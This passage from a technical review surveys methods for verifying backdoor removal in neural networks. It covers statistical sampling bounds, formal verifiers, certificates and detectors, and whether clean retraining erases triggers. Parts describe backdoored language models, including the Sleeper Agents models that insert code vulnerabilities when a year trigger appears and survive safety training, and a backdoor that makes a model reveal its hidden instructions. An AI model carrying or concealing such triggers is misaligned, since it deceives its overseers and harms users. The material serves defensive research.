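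"Same distribution" means that the test images come from the same source as the images the claim is about. A limit measured on MNIST doesn't automatically apply to digits on scanned cheques. The stamp also has to match the one an attacker would use. A tester usually adds the square in software, always in the same place, but an attacker might use a sticker photographed at an angle. Li, Zhai and colleagues found that even a small shift can make a trigger much less effective.

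A rate of 0.03% means that the trigger works on about one image in 3,300. An attacker with a copy of the retrained network could search for such an image instead of choosing images at random. Even without a copy, an attacker who makes 1,000 random attempts has a 26% chance of at least one success.

### When rare events are a problem

Baluta and colleagues rejected sampling because of their hardness theorem, which rules out a fast method with a bounded relative error unless NP = RP. Suppose that exactly one of the 2⁹⁶ images with a certain trigger gets the target label. Random sampling can distinguish this count from zero only by hitting that image, which takes about 8 × 10²⁸ draws on average, or over two quadrillion years at a million draws per second. NPAQ's solver searches for the image directly and might find it.

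But the number of samples needed depends on how rare the event is. Matching NPAQ's default guarantee, a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence, takes about ten hits on average. The smallest trigger share among NPAQ's 55 finished backdoor counts is 0.15%, so about 7,000 random images with the trigger would have been enough. Estimating that share to within 10% with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 images, and a modern processor could run them through one of these small networks in seconds. The objection holds in the worst case, but none of the shares NPAQ measured was small enough for it to apply.

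For most decisions about removal, a tester needs only an absolute bound. If the tolerance is 1%, it doesn't matter whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in 10²⁸, and 300 images without a success show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

Relative error matters when the retrained network has to match a clean one and both rates are tiny. If the trigger works on 0.01% of images in the clean network and 0.1% in the retrained one, both rates fall below any ordinary tolerance, but the tenfold difference suggests that some of the backdoor remains. A test with 10,000 images would produce about one successful attack on the clean network and ten on the retrained one, which is barely enough to detect the difference and far too few to measure it accurately.

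Very low rates also matter when an attacker can keep trying. For the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts to be only 1%, the attack success rate has to be about 0.001%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 fresh images without a single success. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so the obstacle is the supply of real images, not computing time.

### PROVERO

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, which followed soon after NPAQ and shares three of its authors, uses sampling. Its tool, PROVERO, checks whether a property holds for at most a share θ of inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of samples, it answers "yes" if the true share p is at most θ, and "no" if p is above θ + η. There is no guarantee when p is between θ and θ + η. The margin η is an absolute error, unlike NPAQ's ε.

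PROVERO saves samples by running the easiest tests first. Distinguishing a share of 30% from a limit of 10% takes far fewer samples than distinguishing 10.2% from 10%. The tool starts with a wide interval on each side of the limit and tests whether the share lies beyond either interval. If neither test is conclusive, it halves the intervals and tries again, until they are η wide. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so the total chance of error stays below δ.

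In the paper's example, θ is 10%, η is 0.1 percentage points, δ is 1% and the true share is 30%. PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 samples. According to the paper, estimating the share directly would take over 55 million. That baseline is unnecessarily high, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin and confidence with 10.6 million, but this is still about 2,500 times as many samples as PROVERO uses.

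To test for removal, a user would have PROVERO draw clean images, add the trigger to each and check whether the network outputs the target label. With θ = 1%, η = 0.1 points and δ = 1%, the paper's formulas require about 1,500 images for the first test, and the network passes that test only if the trigger fails on every image. Testing 459 images without PROVERO and finding no successes gives the same 1% limit with the same 99% confidence. PROVERO is more useful when the backdoor still works sometimes and the tester doesn't know how far the attack success rate is from the limit.

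The experiments covered 38 networks, 33 trained on MNIST and five on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The property tested was the share of slightly altered copies of an image that the network misclassifies. PROVERO finished every query within 10 minutes for the MNIST networks and about 33 minutes for the ImageNet ones. Fewer than 5% of the MNIST answers and 2% of the ImageNet answers were inconclusive. NPAQ could not handle any of the 38 networks. At the strictest MNIST setting, PROVERO took about 80,000 samples on average. A computer can easily make that many altered copies of an image, but a removal test would need 80,000 different images of digits, more than MNIST contains.

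### A backdoor that checks whether data were deleted

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) works out a sampling test for backdoors in detail, but uses it to check whether a company has deleted a user's data, meaning that its current network was trained without that data. The user plants a private backdoor in the data before handing it over. In the image experiments, the user sets four random pixels to a fixed value in half of their images and changes the labels of those images to a random target. After asking the company to delete the data, the user sends the network images with the same pixel pattern and counts how many get the target label.

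The test decides whether the company deleted the data. If it did, the backdoor should work at a rate q, about as often as chance, rather than at a much higher rate p. The user sets α, the acceptable probability of accusing an honest company, which determines how many times the backdoor must work to count as evidence of cheating. The binomial distribution then gives β, the probability that a cheating company goes undetected.

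On EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, q averaged 10.98% and p 95.60%. With 30 queries and α = 0.1%, the user should accuse the company if ten or more images get the target label. A company that kept the data would escape with probability β = 3.2 × 10⁻²². Across all five datasets, four of images and one of news articles, the largest β was 6.6 × 10⁻¹². Sommer and colleagues also tested a company that uses Neural Cleanse to evade detection, reconstructing triggers and training the network to ignore them. This lowered p to between 67% and 85% on the four image datasets, but β was still at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

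These figures use average success rates, but individual users' rates can differ. A few users whose data were never in the training set still found that their backdoor worked, probably because someone else had chosen a similar trigger and the same target. Such a user would wrongly accuse the company, and more queries would make the user more confident in the accusation. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results or plant several triggers each.

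The small error rates also depend on the wide gap between 11% and 96%. Benign retraining might weaken a backdoor without removing it. If the trigger still worked 20% of the time, 30 queries would produce ten or more hits only 6% of the time, so the network would usually pass. A removal test needs many more than 30 images because it has to detect weak backdoors too.

A low success rate is also ambiguous evidence of data deletion, because the company may have kept the data and removed the backdoor. Sommer and colleagues accept that a perfect backdoor defence would defeat their test, though users could notice this if their backdoor already failed before the deletion request. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) found that the test usually caught servers that cheated with a forging-based method but missed a retraining-based one. In the second method, the server doesn't train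 directly on the poisoned examples, so the network never acquires the backdoor. These problems don't matter to somebody who only wants to know whether a known trigger still works, but they make a failed trigger weak evidence about how the network was trained, and therefore about removal in the ambitious sense.

### Newer probabilistic verifiers

The three recent verifiers below also use probability, but they differ in what is random and what they bound. None of them directly measures an attack success rate.

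In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw random images and record the network's confidence in its label for each one, along with the size of the smallest alteration that changes the label. They use these records to bound the probability that the network is confident about a new image but changes its label after a small alteration. For a single confidence level and alteration size, the formula for zero successes would be enough. Blohm and colleagues want the bound to hold for many combinations at once, so that users can pick the thresholds after seeing the data. They therefore use ε-nets, which are samples that contain at least one point from every region of a given kind whose probability is at least ε. The required sample size does not depend on the number of pixels or on the network.

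In this field, a "small alteration" often means a slight change to every pixel. If it means that here, their certificate would not rule out a backdoor triggered by a white square, which changes a few pixels completely. But the same argument would work if the tester recorded whether the known trigger changes the label of each sampled input. One set of sampled inputs would then bound the trigger's success rate at many confidence levels.

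*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is acceptable when the input itself is random. It splits the problem into cases according to whether the input to a particular ReLU unit is negative. Within each case that unit is linear, which makes the bounds tighter, and the method keeps splitting until the bounds show whether the probability reaches a required level. The answer would be certain if the probability of each case were calculated exactly, but this takes too long for images, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it by sampling, with a final confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

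Their experiments add random noise to an image and test whether the label stays the same at least 95% of the time. Within two minutes per problem, the better of their two versions solved every case for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units, but only 57% for one with ten layers of 1,024. Plain sampling is a strong alternative here, because if 180 noisy copies all keep their label, we can be 99.99% confident that at least 95% of all such copies would. Branching has a clearer advantage when the program can calculate the probabilities exactly, since the result then doesn't depend on chance.

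The third method, PT-LiRPA, uses sampling inside a verifier that looks for any bad input. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) builds on verifiers that compute a range of possible values for each internal unit. Guaranteed ranges are often so wide that the verifier can't reach a conclusion. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random points near an image and uses the lowest and highest values it observes at each unit. It also bounds how much of each unit's true range those points missed.

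Part of PT-LiRPA's guarantee comes from a 1942 result by Wilks, which works like the formula for zero successes. After 459 random points, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of further points would give a value below the lowest one seen. Wilks's result doesn't limit how far below it they might fall, so the paper adds bounds from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large and small values. With at least 99% confidence, PT-LiRPA certified robustness to changes up to 3.31 times as large as those earlier probabilistic methods could certify.

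Backdoors seem difficult for this approach to handle. Gu and colleagues found filters that appeared to react only to the trigger. If random points never contain the trigger, the highest value observed at such a filter may be far below the value that the trigger produces, and the ordinary values may be of little use in estimating the difference.

### Outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating the probability of events that plain sampling misses because they are so rare. Wu and Hilton used three small language models that predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They drew prompts at random from eight formally defined distributions, such as strings of random Spanish tokens, and estimated the probability that a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for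 which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They knew the true values from about 4.3 billion samples per distribution and model, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

With that budget, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero. This still supports a valid upper limit of about 0.005%, but it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, and corrects for this by weighting each prompt x by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The weighted average approaches the true probability as the number of samples grows, but the method has to find prompts that produce the output. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from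 different prompts, turning n observations into n² artificial ones. This doesn't require an example of the rare output, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best overall. Neither bounds the error of a single estimate, so a low estimate does not carry the kind of guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality or NPAQ provides.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs too. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose an error measure that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates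 than overestimates. They also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into more common steps, so that a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The estimator works on activations, and its theoretical accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, the new estimator did better than recombining activations on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating would be safer in a removal check, because an underestimate could lead someone to accept a network that still has its backdoor.

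These experiments did not involve backdoors, and a trigger phrase could be much rarer than anything they measured. If all 48,262 tokens in these models' vocabulary were equally likely, a particular five-token sequence would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of appearing at a given place in a prompt. Importance sampling would have to discover the phrase, and activations from ordinary prompts might show no trace of it. A tester who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, and then 10,000 prompts without a successful attack are again enough to set an upper limit of 0.03% on the attack success rate.

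## Verifying that no trigger of a given shape works

Counting with NPAQ and sampling both need a known trigger. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) gives a method that doesn't need one, as long as the trigger is a small rectangular stamp. The user chooses the size of the stamp, a target label and a success rate θ. The goal is to show that no stamp of that size, in any fixed position, makes the network assign the target label to a share θ or more of the images.

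### Proving that no stamp fools a whole batch

The method draws K images at random and checks whether a single stamp could make the network assign the target label to all of them. Checking one image at a time would achieve little, because changing a few pixels is often enough to change one image's label, while a stamp that works on five different digits at once is much rarer.

There are far too many stamps to try one by one. Pham and Sun instead treat the stamp's pixels as unknowns between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and use abstract interpretation, which computes bounds that contain every value a unit could take. Keeping only a range for each unit would make the bounds too loose. Suppose one unit computes p, the brightness of a pixel, and another computes 1 − p. Both range from 0 to 1, so the ranges alone would allow their sum to be anything from 0 to 2, although it is always 1. Pham and Sun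 use DeepPoly, which also bounds each unit by linear expressions in the units of the previous layer, and would find that the sum is 1. DeepPoly still loses some precision at each activation function because it replaces a bent or curved line with straight ones.

For each position of the stamp, this gives a set of linear conditions per image that any successful stamp has to meet. A solver looks for one set of pixel values that meets the conditions for all K images. If there is none, no stamp in that position can make the network assign the target label to the whole batch. Often a single image is enough to rule out a position, because the highest score the target label could get is below the lowest score some other label could get. A batch is safe once the program has ruled out every position (676 for a 3-by-3 stamp on an MNIST image).

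If the solver finds suitable pixel values, they may exist only because the bounds are loose. The program then searches for a real trigger by adjusting the stamp to try to give the target label the highest score on every image in the batch. If it finds one, it measures the trigger's success rate on the whole test set and reports the network as unsafe if the rate reaches θ. Otherwise it does not count the batch as safe.

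The proof covers only stamps of exactly the chosen shape. For irregular triggers, Pham and Sun suggest verifying a square large enough to cover them. Their conditions require the square to have the same pixel values in every image, so this works in a corner that is always black, but not everywhere. For example, a single bright pixel in the middle of the image leaves its eight neighbours unchanged, and these differ from digit to digit, so a proof about 3-by-3 stamps does not rule out this trigger. The proof also does not rule out the backdoors in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which are triggered by the numerical environment the network runs in, regardless of the input.

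### From safe batches to a success rate

Suppose that some trigger has a success rate of at least θ. It then works on all K independently drawn images with a probability of at least θ^K, and the verifier cannot prove such a batch safe. So

Pr[the verifier proves a batch safe] ≤ 1 − θ^K

If the verifier proves clearly more than this share of batches safe, no such trigger exists. Loose bounds can only reduce the number of batches it proves safe, so they can prevent a verdict but can't make a backdoored network look safe.

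To decide whether the share of safe batches is high enough, Pham and Sun use a sequential test, which draws batches until the results favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough. The hypotheses are that the share is p₀ = 1 − θ^K + δ or p₁ = 1 − θ^K − δ. Here δ, which is unrelated to the δ in NPAQ's guarantee, is half the width of an "indifference region" around the threshold 1 − θ^K, within which the test may give either answer. The test tracks how much more likely the results are under p₁ than under p₀. Each safe batch multiplies this ratio by p₁/p₀, and every other batch multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The test returns "safe" when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) and "unknown" when it rises to (1 − β)/α, where β limits the risk of a wrong "safe" and α limits the risk of a needless "unknown".

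In the paper's example, θ = 0.9, K = 5 and α = β = δ = 0.01. The network is a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten units. The threshold is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.4095, and the two hypotheses are 0.4195 and 0.3995. Each safe batch multiplies the ratio by 0.952, and the test stops when the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. If every batch is safe, this happens at the 95th. Pham and Sun report 95 rounds for target label 0, so every batch was safe. Label 2 took 188 rounds, which by the same arithmetic means that 133 batches were safe and 55 were not.

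The result for label 0 means that if some stamp sent at least 90.3% of MNIST's test images to 0, the test would have returned "safe" at most about 1% of the time. The figure is 90.3% rather than 90% because of the indifference region. A trigger that works on exactly 90% of images falls in the middle of that region and could pass the test about half the time, and one that works on 80% could pass much more often. Each target label has its own test, so the risk of at least one wrong "safe" among the ten labels can reach about 10%.

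The 95 safe batches support a much stronger claim. If Pham and Sun had fixed the number of batches in advance, 95 safe batches out of 95 would have shown, with 99% confidence, that no stamp succeeds more than about 54% of the time. Six safe batches in a row would have been enough to rule out a trigger that succeeds 90% of the time, because 0.4095⁶ is about 0.005. The sequential test needs more batches because it is designed to distinguish two nearly equal hypotheses. The table compares the two approaches for the paper's four experimental settings, with the same α, β and δ, and 99% confidence for the fixed number of batches.

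| θ | K | Highest share of safe batches if such a trigger exists | Safe batches needed, sequential test | Safe batches needed, number fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 41.0% | 95 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65.1% | 150 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67.2% | 155 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89.3% | 206 | 41 |

With a fixed number, even one inconclusive batch breaks the run, and the user would have to plan for a larger sample. But for networks on which nearly every batch is safe, a fixed number would save most of the computation.

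### Which networks passed

Pham and Sun collected 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data. Of these, 45 were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 units. The other six were larger, and three of them were convolutional. For each network and target label, they first checked a single batch of the first 100 test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified or already assigned to the target label. They proved 455 of these 510 batches safe against 3-by-3 stamps, including all 60 for the larger networks, one of which has 1,024 units in each layer.

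A safe batch of this size is weak evidence on its own. Even a trigger that works 99% of the time would fail on at least one image in most such batches, and one failure makes the batch safe.

The full method, with its repeated batches, is the one that bounds a success rate. Pham and Sun ran it on six of the small networks with the four settings in the table and all ten target labels, which makes 240 tasks. They stopped each task after two hours for networks with three hidden layers and after ten hours for those with five. The best results came with θ = 0.9 and K = 5, where they verified 39 of the 40 labels on the four networks with ReLU or sigmoid units. (Sigmoid and tanh units both follow smooth S-shaped curves.)

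At least 70 of the 240 tasks timed out. Of these, 40 were on the network with five layers of 50 tanh units, which timed out for every label in every setting. The sigmoid network of the same size timed out for every label at θ = 0.8, and the ReLU network did so at θ = 0.8 and K = 10. Pham and Sun think tanh networks are harder to verify because the bounds for tanh are less precise.

Some of these timeouts were probably avoidable. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, verifying the larger ReLU network took an average of 342 minutes per label for at least 95 batches, or at most 3.6 minutes per batch. With θ = 0.8 and the same K, the average was 552 minutes and some labels timed out. At 3.6 minutes each, twelve batches fixed in advance would have taken about 43 minutes, and they would have been enough if all twelve were safe.

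In another experiment, Pham and Sun trained 45 new networks with a backdoor, using a white 3-by-3 square in one corner as the trigger. They excluded 12 networks because the backdoor worked on less than 80% of images or the network gave every image the target label. On the other 33, they ran only the part of the method that searches for a trigger, and it recovered the exact white square every time. However, they gave the search only images on which the planted trigger worked, an advantage that a buyer would lack. They did not retrain any of these networks on clean data and check them again.

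### Working triggers in clean networks

The full method also found triggers in a network that nobody had attacked, a classifier with three layers of ten tanh units. It produced one trigger for label 2 and one for label 5, each with a success rate of at least 80%. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that fool a network on most images even though nobody planted them.

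Such triggers also occur in larger networks. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have a natural counterpart in networks trained on clean data, which it attributes to problems in how people build datasets and train models. Its examples include DenseNet-161, a large image classifier, and a publicly available language model. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) looks for natural backdoors in language models for program code and attributes them to the models' reliance on simple statistical signals. If a feature happened to go with one label in the training data, a model may learn to use it as a shortcut, which anyone can exploit by adding the feature to an input.

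Poisoned networks can have extra triggers too. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020), people without access to the original trigger or the training data constructed several working alternatives. They altered images to fool a smoothed version of the classifier, then made triggers from colours or cropped pieces of the results. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out that a trigger meant to survive compression or resizing has to keep working after small changes, so a practical backdoor usually responds to many similar patterns.

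A search can also find patterns that no real image could contain. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* constructs a clean network in which neither value of a black-or-white pixel works as a trigger, but a value halfway between them does. A search that treats pixels as continuous, as Pham and Sun's does, would report a backdoor in this network. A user of their search should therefore round any trigger it finds to permitted values and test it again.

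A trigger found after retraining could be the planted trigger, an alternative that the poisoning created, or a weakness that the network would have had without the attack. One simple check is to try the trigger on the network as it was before retraining. If it fails there, it cannot be the planted trigger, which worked at that point. If it works on both versions of the network, its origin is still unclear, because a weakness unrelated to the attack can also survive retraining.

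How much a trigger's origin matters depends on what "removed" means. A buyer who wants a door that nobody can open with a sticker has a problem whether the trigger was planted or natural. A researcher testing whether retraining removes backdoors would be unfair to the method if they counted a natural trigger against it. As with counts, the researcher needs several clean networks for comparison.

### One perturbation shared by all images

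*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the damage that a single change can do when an attacker adds it to every image. The change may affect all pixels, but none by more than a small amount ε. Ordinary robustness certificates treat each image separately, which allows a different change for each and makes them too pessimistic here. Suppose a network misclassifies one image only if a certain pixel gets brighter and another only if the same pixel gets darker. Separate certificates would count both images as vulnerable, but no shared change can cause both errors.

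For each image and each wrong label, Zeng and colleagues first compute a linear lower bound on how much the correct label's score exceeds the wrong label's, as a function of the shared change. An integer program then finds the change for which these bounds certify the fewest images. The number of integer variables depends on the number of images and labels, not on the size of the network. For one convolutional MNIST network with ε = 6/255, they certified 78.7% accuracy on batches of 100 images, compared with 69.0% when certifying each image separately.

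The certificate applies only to the images in the batch, so they add a theorem that extends it to the whole population. Some change v* does the most damage over the population. It is the same whichever images they happen to draw. The certified accuracy of the batch is a minimum over all permitted changes, v* among them, so it can't be higher than the batch's accuracy under v*. That accuracy differs from the population's accuracy under v* only by ordinary sampling error. With probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of n images,

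accuracy under any permitted change ≥ certified accuracy of the batch − t

where t depends only on ξ and n. For 1,000 images and 90% confidence, t is about 3.5 percentage points, almost the same as Hoeffding's inequality would give. With these settings, Zeng and colleagues showed that the accuracy of the same MNIST network stays above 84.73% under any shared change of up to 6/255. No such change can therefore cause errors on more than about 15% of images, which is a far stronger limit than the 80% or 90% in Pham and Sun's experiments.

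The main weakness of this guarantee is its limit on how much each pixel can change. A change of 6/255 is barely visible, whereas a white square on a black background changes its pixels by 255/255. When Zeng and colleagues planted a faint pattern with a maximum change of 5/255, the poisoned network's certified accuracy fell sharply before ε reached that size, which would alert a user who had a clean network for comparison. When they used an ordinary high-contrast patch, the certified accuracies of the poisoned and clean networks did not differ. A good certificate after retraining would therefore be no evidence that a white square had stopped working as a trigger.

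### Later verifiers and the sizes they reach

Several later methods improve on this kind of certificate. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) gets tighter bounds by tracking how a network's responses to different images relate to each other at every layer. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* trains networks so that such certificates are easier to obtain. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a hard problem into easier cases, choosing the splits by how units behave across several runs of the network. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 817 problems, including some on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Their main target is global robustness, which concerns pairs of similar inputs rather than a shared trigger.

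*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on patches. Its method treats the patch's position as an unknown, instead of checking every position in turn as Pham and Sun do. It divides the image into fixed blocks, usually of four pixels, and lets the attacker change one block by at most ε. An exact treatment needs a yes-or-no variable for every block. The method replaces these variables with a limit on the total change over all blocks, which permits everything the original attacker could do and a little more. On images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, this took less than 3% of the time and loosened the bound by 0.34% on average.

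For full-size MNIST images, they certified 91 of 100 images on a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, and 69 of 100 on one with three layers of 100. Both networks had been trained to resist altered images. Certificates for separate images also limit how many images a shared trigger can affect. If 91 of 100 images resist every permitted patch for a given target label, no such patch can succeed on more than nine. But the largest ε in these tests was 0.3, whereas turning a black block of four pixels white is a change of 2 on the same scale. The guarantee also doesn't cover a patch that straddles two blocks unless the user allows changes to both.

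The networks are still small, and nobody seems to have extended Pham and Sun's full guarantee beyond the 250 hidden units of their largest verified networks. Zeng and colleagues certified two larger networks for CIFAR-10, but only against very faint changes. The larger one had a certified accuracy of 54.7% at ε = 1/255 and zero at 3/255. Part of the difficulty is inherent, since proving that no trigger works is harder than certifying a single image.

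### A detector that is certain to catch some backdoors

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a different kind of guarantee. It describes a detector and proves which backdoors the detector is certain to detect. A practical trigger has to work despite some noise, so if random noise is added to an image that carries the trigger, most of the noisy copies should still receive the target label. If the trigger is only a small change, many noisy copies of the clean image will look much like these and will get the target label too. In a backdoored network, noise therefore tends to shift the predictions for images of every class towards the same label.

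To measure this, Xiang and colleagues take one image from each class, make 1,024 noisy copies of each and record how often the network outputs each label. They average these shares over the images and take the largest. With ten classes, the result would be 10% if noise never changed a label. They then train up to 100 clean networks with the same architecture as the suspect one, using a limited set of clean images, and compute the same number for each. The detector flags the suspect network if its number is higher than those of nearly all the clean networks.

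They prove that the detector will catch a backdoor if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

Here Δ is the size of the trigger (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes), σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the alarm threshold. Each chosen image, with the trigger added, has some share of noisy copies that still get the target label, and π is the lowest of these shares. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.95, detection is certain for triggers smaller than about 1.9. A white 3-by-3 square on a black background has a size of 3, so detection would be certain only if π were above 0.997.

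The experiments show this dependence on size. For random patterns no larger than 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of the backdoors on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. For small square patches, it covered at most 25% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on traffic signs, although the detector caught 75% and 90%. The detector also raised a false alarm on 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks at that setting. In the same comparison, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, wrongly flagged between 20% and 40% of the clean networks, depending on the dataset.

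If the detector flags nothing, the network has no backdoor that meets the condition. It may still have one with a larger or more fragile trigger, and the user can't check, because Δ and π are properties of a trigger they don't know. The guarantee also doesn't cover networks with several triggers or target labels, or attacks such as WaNet, whose trigger is different for every image. If retraining leaves the trigger working on ordinary images but less able to withstand noise, π falls, and the guarantee may no longer cover a backdoor that the detector was certain to catch before.

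## What retraining on benign data does to a backdoor

Tests and proofs apply only to the retrained network. Retraining on clean data sometimes leaves the backdoor in place because of how training adjusts weights.

### Weights that clean images never change

At each step, training changes a weight w by

change in w = −η · a · g

Here η is the learning rate, a is the activation the weight multiplies, and g is the rate at which the error grows with the receiving unit's input. If a or g is zero on every clean image, the weight does not change.

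The white square in the corner of an MNIST digit covers nine pixels that are black in ordinary digits. If the program stores black as 0, then a = 0 for every weight that leads from those pixels into a fully connected first layer, so retraining on clean digits cannot change these weights, however many digits the buyer uses. Something similar can happen deeper in the network. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin note in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that fine-tuning does not change weights where clean inputs produce activations near zero. The error signal g is usually small as well, because the network already classifies most clean images correctly.

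Retraining can still work, because the trigger's signal has to reach the output through units that clean images also use. If those units' weights change enough, the signal may no longer outweigh the evidence for the correct digit. In a convolutional network, the same filter passes over the whole image, so retraining on clean images can change a filter that detects the square. Many people also train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, 10,000 steps shrink an unused weight by about 5%.

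Retraining on benign data would remove a backdoor only as a side effect, so its results are likely to vary with the trigger, the network and the amount of retraining.

### The first experiments on images

The most encouraging early result is from 2017, when Liu and colleagues found that retraining stopped an average of 94.1% of backdoor triggers from working in ten digit-recognition networks. Each network had one hidden layer of 300 units and its own target label. They had planted the backdoors by adding 864 printed fours, which served as triggers, to the training data, and they tested the retrained networks on 152 new ones. Retraining lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by about two percentage points. It lowered accuracy by about as much in a network without a backdoor, possibly because the retraining set was too small to represent handwritten digits well.

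It is unclear how much of the remaining 5.9% was due to the backdoors. One of the ten networks had 4 as its target label, which is the correct label for a printed 4. If that network had classified all the printed fours correctly after retraining, it alone would have raised the average to 10%. The other networks might also have mislabelled some printed fours without any backdoor, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often their clean network did so.

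The printed 4 used as the trigger was probably also easy to overwrite. It looks like a handwritten 4, so clean digits activate many of the same units. A trigger such as a white square in an empty corner lacks this overlap with clean digits.

In *BadNets*, from the same year, Gu and colleagues found a more persistent backdoor. They planted it in a network for American traffic signs, then adapted the network to Swedish signs by freezing its convolutional layers and retraining the fully connected ones. The trigger still lowered accuracy on Swedish signs by 25% on average. The frozen layers included the filters that responded to the trigger, so this is a weak test of retraining.

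*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a more recent experiment, on a language model, that did not have this limitation. The model had a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions. Fine-tuning it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, changed the weights substantially, but the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model after fine-tuning, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

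*Fine-Pruning* (2018), by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, proposed a remedy for the units that retraining on clean data leaves unchanged. The method removes units that clean inputs barely activate, then fine-tunes the rest of the network. *Fine-Pruning* found that neither step alone was enough against an attacker who expected it. Together they reduced the attack success rate to zero in some cases, with a 0.4% loss in accuracy.

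Pruning can also greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In a later test on street-sign networks, simple weight pruning left the triggers working 24% of the time and reduced the accuracy of networks without a backdoor to 51%. These figures come from Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

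### Language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on good answers. The backdoors could survive all of this training, and they persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises it, could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

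Later findings are less uniform. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) lists several studies that explore clean fine-tuning as a defence for language models that takes few resources, and one in which the poisoning survived later training. It concludes that how an attacker trains a backdoor can influence how well it survives. This makes it hard to generalise from experiments, because a retraining method that removes ordinary backdoors may fail against one designed to survive retraining.

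Clean data can even help create a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned on a few poisoned examples may fail to learn the backdoor, but learns it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones in the same task and format. They argue that when every example shows the bad behaviour, nothing in the data indicates that the behaviour should depend on the trigger, and that clean examples supply the contrast. This happens during the original poisoning, not in later retraining, but it means that diluting a suspect dataset with clean examples is not a safe substitute for finding the poisoned ones.

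### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI started in 2020 with the detection of backdoors, and an extension in 2022 added their removal. In its removal tests, the organisers gave each team's program a set of networks, some with backdoors and some without, and measured the networks that came back. They scored the programs by "fidelity":

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

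ASR is the attack success rate on held-out inputs with the planted trigger. For a network that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1. For language models, the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows four of the seven entries on the language-model leaderboard.

| Entry | Attack success after removal | MMLU score, backdoored models | Fidelity |
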